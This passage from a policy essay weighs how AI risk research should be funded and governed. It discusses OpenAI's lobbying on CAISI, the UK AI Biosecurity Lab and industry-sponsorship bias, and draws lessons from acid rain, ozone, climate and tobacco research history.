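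Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar message to Washington that week, asking for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and opposing any requirement for government approval. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, read the visit as an attempt to keep a voluntary review from becoming a mandatory licence, which would mean that OpenAI supports government testing partly to avoid regulation.

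OpenAI says openly in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* that the goal "is not to create a regulator that approves or blocks deployments". The company would also gain from having one set of federal rules instead of many state ones. Its head of global affairs argued in July that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources from safety (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

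The deadline is the weakest part of the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the compulsory evaluation binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". At $10 million a year, CAISI might often fail to evaluate a model in time, and the requirement would then lapse for that model. Congress could therefore weaken the rule for everyone by leaving the budget unchanged.

But OpenAI's support for regulation suggests that delay is not its only aim. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for rules including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported its support for the FRONTIER Act's approach. The blogger Zvi thought the June document understated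 the problem, but still wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it "exceeds expectations a lot". A larger budget for CAISI would be useful whatever OpenAI's reasons for wanting one.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists up to £300 million in support, of which only £100 million is public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

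A credit is a right to use a company's models up to a stated value. The lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy reagents. If another developer releases a better biology model, the lab can't spend Anthropic's credits on it. The lab also may not need as many credits as it gets. If it would otherwise have spent £30 million of its own cash on model use, £200 million of credits are worth £30 million to it, plus the value of any extra work it would not have paid for.

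If the lab employs 100 people and both the credits and the public money are spread over five years, each employee would have £400,000 in credits per year, and £200,000 in public money to cover pay, equipment and everything else. AI agents can use a lot of credits, but people still have to check their work and test the results on real biological material.

The £200 million is the price the companies set for the credits, and running the models normally costs them less. If that cost were half the price, the companies would give up at most £100 million, and less if they had spare computing capacity. They also gain a prominent user and early knowledge of what biologists need.

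The access could be worth more than the credits. OpenAI has promised its most capable relevant models through a restricted biodefence programme, and public money could not buy access to them if the company refused to sell it.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the announcement gave no director, site or start date, and no period for the £100 million. Stan also reported that the chip maker Nvidia had pledged $250 million to British AI safety research earlier in October, again as computing power.

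The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its first two tasks mostly involve using AI against disease, so little of the money counts as AI risk research, although the lab's remit includes biological threats that AI makes worse. The lab will also help inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, so Anthropic and OpenAI will be supplying a body that advises a regulator on products their models may help design. The £100 million of public money makes the lab less dependent on the two companies for its survival, but much of its daily work could stop if they withdrew.

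### Whether sponsors change the findings

Medicine has the best evidence on this. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) brought together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
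| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If half of the independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is more relevant to an AI risk institute, which studies harms, but it is too imprecise to show a difference either way.

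The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias probably comes from choices those measures don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving an unfavorable result unpublished. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies might mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work.

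AI developers have the same choices about which tests to run, which rival to compare themselves with and which scores to publish. AI has no equivalent of the public registries where drug companies must list many trials in advance. DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro, for instance, made the model look better than CAISI's tests did. This is a single case, and CAISI has its own national interest in how Chinese models compare.

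The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply directly to AI research, though. Rivals and universities can repeat a test on a released model in days, whereas a drug trial is much harder to repeat. A company that sponsors basic research on alignment, as several do through the Alignment Project, has less to gain from a particular answer than one that sponsors a test of its own product. The review also offers little evidence about compulsory fees, because it mostly covers companies that chose what to fund.

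### Whose money, and who chooses the research

The usual argument for making developers pay is that they create the risk and keep the profits, so taxpayers who never use a chatbot shouldn't have to pay to find out whether it helps terrorists. The companies can also afford it. Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so its £100 million of credits, even at full price, are about 1% of that.

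Developers also know the most about their models, and no outsider can properly test an unreleased one without their help. This is a better reason to make them cooperate than to let them run the research. OpenAI's own blueprint says the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence.

Those who want only public funding can point to the Cochrane review. They can also point to the research that nobody proposes because it would annoy a sponsor, which a study of published results can't measure. But public funding, while it protects researchers from companies, still leaves them exposed to political pressure. CAISI gets its budget from Congress, and the administration still removed its director and reportedly paused its reports.

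The source of the money matters less than who chooses the projects and who controls publication. The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1980 to study air pollution, gets its core funding about equally from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee of scientists selects the studies, and another, which has no part in that choice, reviews the results. When industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles to early death, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data. In 2000 they broadly confirmed the findings, against the interests of the motor industry.

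AI companies have tried funding independent research voluntarily. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in setting up an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. An outside non-profit administered it at first. A shared fund makes it harder for one company to punish a researcher, but the companies still decide how much to contribute. The Institute for Progress supports creating a NIST Foundation that could take money from industry and philanthropists for fellowships and joint projects, but the institute says CAISI's core work should continue to be funded by congressional appropriations.

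Britain already requires gambling companies to fund research through a levy. Their contributions to research and treatment were voluntary for years, and critics argued that this gave the companies too much influence. Since April 2025 the government has charged them 0.1% to 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. It expects to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research through UKRI, which selects projects without the companies' involvement.

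A British AI levy could copy this, although it would reach only sales in Britain. If those made up 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a 1% levy would raise about £40 million a year, two-thirds of UK AISI's basic budget. The companies might pass the cost on to customers. The yield would also depend heavily on a few firms, so ministers would need to guarantee the budget when the levy raised less. They would also have to decide who may publish results. The Health Effects Institute releases the results of the studies it funds whether or not its sponsors like them, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to do the same.

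## Earlier cases in which governments chose research first

The US government spent about $537 million on acid rain research in the 1980s, and Congress then passed emission limits before the final assessment came out. The government has spent far more on climate research since 1990, but set no binding limit on carbon dioxide until 2010. Research on the ozone layer led to rules more directly, because a 1977 law specified in advance what finding would require regulators to act.

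### The acid rain programme

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. By the late 1970s scientists had found acidified lakes in the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada, and suspected that coal-fired power stations in the Midwest were a cause. Congress responded with the *Acid Precipitation Act of 1980*, which set up a ten-year research effort, later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP).

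The Act called for action on the results, but only "to the extent consistent with existing law", and it gave regulators no new powers. It authorised $5 million for the first year and up to $45 million for the following nine, unless Congress later raised the limit.

Congress did raise funding for acid rain research, after a political stalemate. The Reagan administration and members of Congress from coal states opposed new limits, which they thought could cost $4 billion a year. They argued that nobody knew how many lakes acid rain had damaged or how many more it would damage. Riordan, an official who managed part of the research, writes in *Acid Deposition* that supporters of limits agreed to back research instead on three conditions. Opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision. The research had to have a reasonable chance of greatly reducing the uncertainty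 within five to ten years. And the government had to fund it, much as proponents of the consistency argument say governments should fund AI risk research today.

The government met the funding condition. The table shows NAPAP's budgets, with approximate conversions based on consumer prices. The budget figures come from *Acid Rain Delays and Management Changes in the Federal Research Program* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

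| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $17.4 million | $60 million |
| 1983 | $22.3 million | $75 million |
| 1984 | $28.7 million | $90 million |
| 1985 | $64.9 million | $200 million |
| 1986 | $85.0 million | $255 million |
| 1987 | $85.7 million | $250 million |

NAPAP cost $537 million, according to the Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*, and other estimates range from $500 million to $570 million. In 2026 dollars, that is about $1.5 billion, or $170 million a year, which is close to the highest estimate of what the British and American governments together now spend on AI risk research.

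### What NAPAP found

Early research had concentrated on lakes that scientists already knew were affected, so nobody could say how typical they were. From 1984 NAPAP sampled lakes and streams in many parts of the country, choosing them so that researchers could estimate the total number affected. By 1987 it had also spent more than $27 million on a computer model of how emissions in one place become acid rain in another.

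NAPAP had promised its first assessment for 1985 but published it in September 1987. A new research director, J. Laurence Kulp, had spent much of the delay revising it. The executive summary was reassuring, and critics complained that it did not match the report's scientific chapters.

One dispute was over what counted as a damaged lake. The summary counted only lakes with a pH below 5 (a lower pH means more acid). Schindler (1992), a Canadian ecologist, objected in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* that fish and other life begin to suffer below pH 6, at a tenth of that acidity. He had worked on a lake that researchers deliberately acidified from pH 6.5 to 5.05. The summary would have counted that lake as undamaged, although his team's evidence suggested that such a change would eliminate about a third of the species. Canada's environment minister called the assessment "voodoo science".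 Kulp resigned, and a NAPAP representative soon retracted the summary before Congress.

Under its next director, James Mahoney, NAPAP accepted the pH 6 threshold. It concluded that acid rain was the main source of acidity in 75% of the acidic lakes and 47% of the acidic streams in the areas it surveyed. In 1990, Mahoney described acid rain as a long-term problem that needed permanent measures, but not a crisis. An Environmental Protection Agency official said the findings clearly established the link between emissions and damage, while the National Coal Association said they showed there was time to find cheaper solutions.

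### Why the assessment missed the law

Congress acted before the programme ended. By 1989 members had introduced bills to cut sulphur dioxide by at least ten million tons a year, while NAPAP did not expect a formal evaluation of its main computer model until at least 1992, according to GAO's *RADM Helps Focus Acid Rain Debate*. President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990. NAPAP's final assessment, *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program*, came out in 1991. It drew on 27 scientific reports and compared the costs and effectiveness of different controls, information legislators would have wanted.

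Milton Russell, who chaired the board that reviewed NAPAP, thought its influence on the law was virtually nil. In *NAPAP*, he blamed the programme for neglecting assessment and communicating its results late, and he blamed politicians for wanting a law more than a full explanation of the issues. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, think calling NAPAP irrelevant is misleading, because its findings proved useful on other questions. But they agree that it did not supply what Congress needed in 1990. They also cite a former head of one of the agencies involved, who said the administration was in no hurry to publish an assessment that did not support every part of its bill.

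More money would probably not have helped. Russell's board found that NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its budget on assessment, the work of using research findings to compare policies. NAPAP had disbanded its assessment group in the mid-1980s and cut its economic research, because its managers thought natural science was more urgent. Its annual reports were due each January and were supposed to include recommendations to Congress, but they came out 6 to 13 months late and contained no recommendations.

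The order of the research also mattered. In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Janetos, a former EPA research manager, recalls that the programme studied the pollution in the order it travelled, from the chimney through the air to the lake. That seemed logical, but officials mostly wanted to know how much damage there was and whether it would get worse. By the time forests became a concern, most of the money had gone into atmospheric science, and forest studies take years. Janetos would have started the ecological studies at the same time as the atmospheric ones.

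Schindler also thought much of the research was overpriced. His own team spent less than $50,000 to set up an experiment that acidified a wetland, and less than $100,000 a year to run it. NAPAP launched a similar multimillion-dollar experiment in 1988 and cancelled it within months. Schindler was an open critic of NAPAP, and a small experiment cannot replace a national survey, but NAPAP's half-billion-dollar budget did not guarantee that the money went to the right studies.

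### The case for having done the research

The 1990 law required electric utilities to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to 8.5 million tons below their 1980 level by 2010. EPA (1999) credited NAPAP with providing the law's "scientific underpinning", including the finding that power generation produced two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide. Janetos similarly argues that understanding the atmosphere made specific targets and caps possible, even though most of the technical detail never entered the debate. He answers "both yes and no" to whether the investment was worth it.

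The survey of lakes and streams was useful after the law passed because it gave later researchers a baseline for judging whether the limits were reversing the damage, as Peterson and Shriner (2004) point out in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*. Without a baseline, a government can show that emissions have fallen but will struggle to show how much the lakes have benefited. Congress also kept NAPAP going after 1990 with narrower instructions, which included assessing the law's costs, benefits and effectiveness, as NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* records.

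Emissions later fell by more than the limits' goals required, at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. NAPAP contributed only a little to the low cost. The law let companies trade permits, so those that could cut emissions cheaply cut more, and railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to deliver.

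I think the research improved the law, but it is harder to argue that the research led to it. By 1981, many scientists had already concluded that acid deposition had acidified several hundred lakes. Between then and 1990, the politics changed at least as much as the science. Bush had promised action on acid rain, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state that wanted limits, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

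### The ozone law

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Congress funded research at several agencies, as it later did for acid rain. But in 1977 it also required the EPA to regulate any substance affecting the ozone layer, even without proof of harm, if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

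The government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978 under another law. In October 1980 the EPA publicly acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed to freeze production. The Reagan administration then took office and did not act on the proposal. A 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the duty to regulate.

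In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to carry out that duty. If the agency had withdrawn its 1980 notice, a court could have asked it for evidence that CFCs were safe, so scientific uncertainty, which had delayed limits on acid rain, made it harder for the EPA to avoid limits on CFCs. The EPA settled in 1985 and agreed to do more research and support the international talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs.

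Pielke and Betsill argue that the 1977 clause is an important but overlooked reason the United States changed course. They accept that CFCs were also an easier problem, because only a few large companies made them and those companies could develop substitutes. The clause would have achieved little without lawsuits to enforce it.

### Climate research

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 set up a programme to provide "usable information on which to base policy decisions". *Defining "usable" science* (2007) notes that the Act did not define "usable". The Act also did not specify what the government should do with the information. In the early 1990s, Rubin's *Global warming research* warned that the country was repeating the mistakes of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and would get good science that was largely irrelevant to its decisions.

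The programme's budget was about $0.7 billion in fiscal 1990, $1.1 billion in 1992 and $1.7 billion in 2002. The 2002 budget is worth about $3 billion in today's money, more than 15 times the highest estimate of what both governments spend on AI risk research. Much of the programme's money paid for NASA satellites, which are expensive and have uses beyond climate policy.

In March 2001 President George W. Bush decided against limiting carbon dioxide from power stations, citing the incomplete state of climate science, along with energy prices and the lack of technology for capturing the gas. In 2002 his administration combined existing climate research with a new effort to study the main uncertainties, and called the result the Climate Change Science Program. By then the government had been funding climate research on a large scale for twelve years, but it had never said how much evidence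 it would need before regulating.

The 1990 Act required a national assessment at least every four years, but the government published the first in 2000 and the second in 2009. In 2007 a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the law by missing the deadline and ordered it to produce the overdue assessment.

Binding limits came through a different law, the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to regulate pollutants from new cars if it judges that they endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the act covered greenhouse gases and that the EPA could not refuse, for reasons of general policy, to decide whether they were a danger. The EPA found in 2009 that they were, and set its first limits for cars in 2010. It relied heavily on assessments from the federal climate programme, so the research was useful once a law required the agency to act on it.

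### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. They promised to support research into the question and maintained for decades that the link was unproven. The committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave out roughly $300 million before it closed in the late 1990s. That is perhaps $1 billion in today's money, or an average of more than twice CAISI's annual budget each year.

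Many of the scientists were reputable and much of the work was sound. But the council mostly funded basic research on the biology of disease, which was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused cancer, and company lawyers chose some of the projects. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the council to maintain a false impression of scientific doubt. The companies would easily have passed a test of whether those who asked for evidence also paid for it.

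### What carries over to AI

American governments funded research generously on both acid rain and climate, but neither money nor deadlines were enough to bring a decision. The acid rain programme, NAPAP, missed its deadlines without consequence, and the climate programme kept missing one until somebody sued. A legal duty to act on a stated finding worked best when combined with a right to sue if officials did not act.

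Neither Britain nor the United States has a law of this kind for AI. The British conditions of February 2024 covered the right questions but included no deadline for answering them and no duty to legislate afterwards. H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI, is weaker than the 1980 Act in this respect because it would also bar regulators from acting on what companies told the centre.

Earlier cases are only a rough guide because AI changes much faster. The decision to study acid rain for ten years rested on the assumption that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years. Sulphur dioxide behaved the same way in 1990 as in 1980, so early findings stayed valid. A government that postpones AI rules for ten years would need a similar assumption about systems that nobody has built yet, and much of its early evidence would be about models that companies had since replaced. However, testing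 an AI model can take days, whereas acidifying a lake takes years, so AI research should produce its first useful results in less than a decade.

Acid rain was also easier to observe than AI risk. Researchers could sample a lake by helicopter without a power company's permission, and they could count the lakes that had lost their fish. AI institutes need companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models, and they have no past catastrophes to count. The ozone case is more encouraging because Congress asked for a reasonable expectation of harm instead of evidence that it had already occurred. As a result, the 1977 clause and the spray-can ban both came years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

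A similar clause for AI would be harder to write. CFCs were one family of chemicals with one main danger, while AI could help a hacker, mislead a voter or escape its operators' control, and each danger would need its own threshold. Present methods could test whether a model crosses some of these thresholds. For instance, a legislature could require a developer to restrict access to a model's ability to help with a dangerous biological task if a controlled trial shows that the model makes beginners much more successful at it. Researchers would then know which trial to run and how precise it had to be, and the government would know roughly what the evidence would cost.
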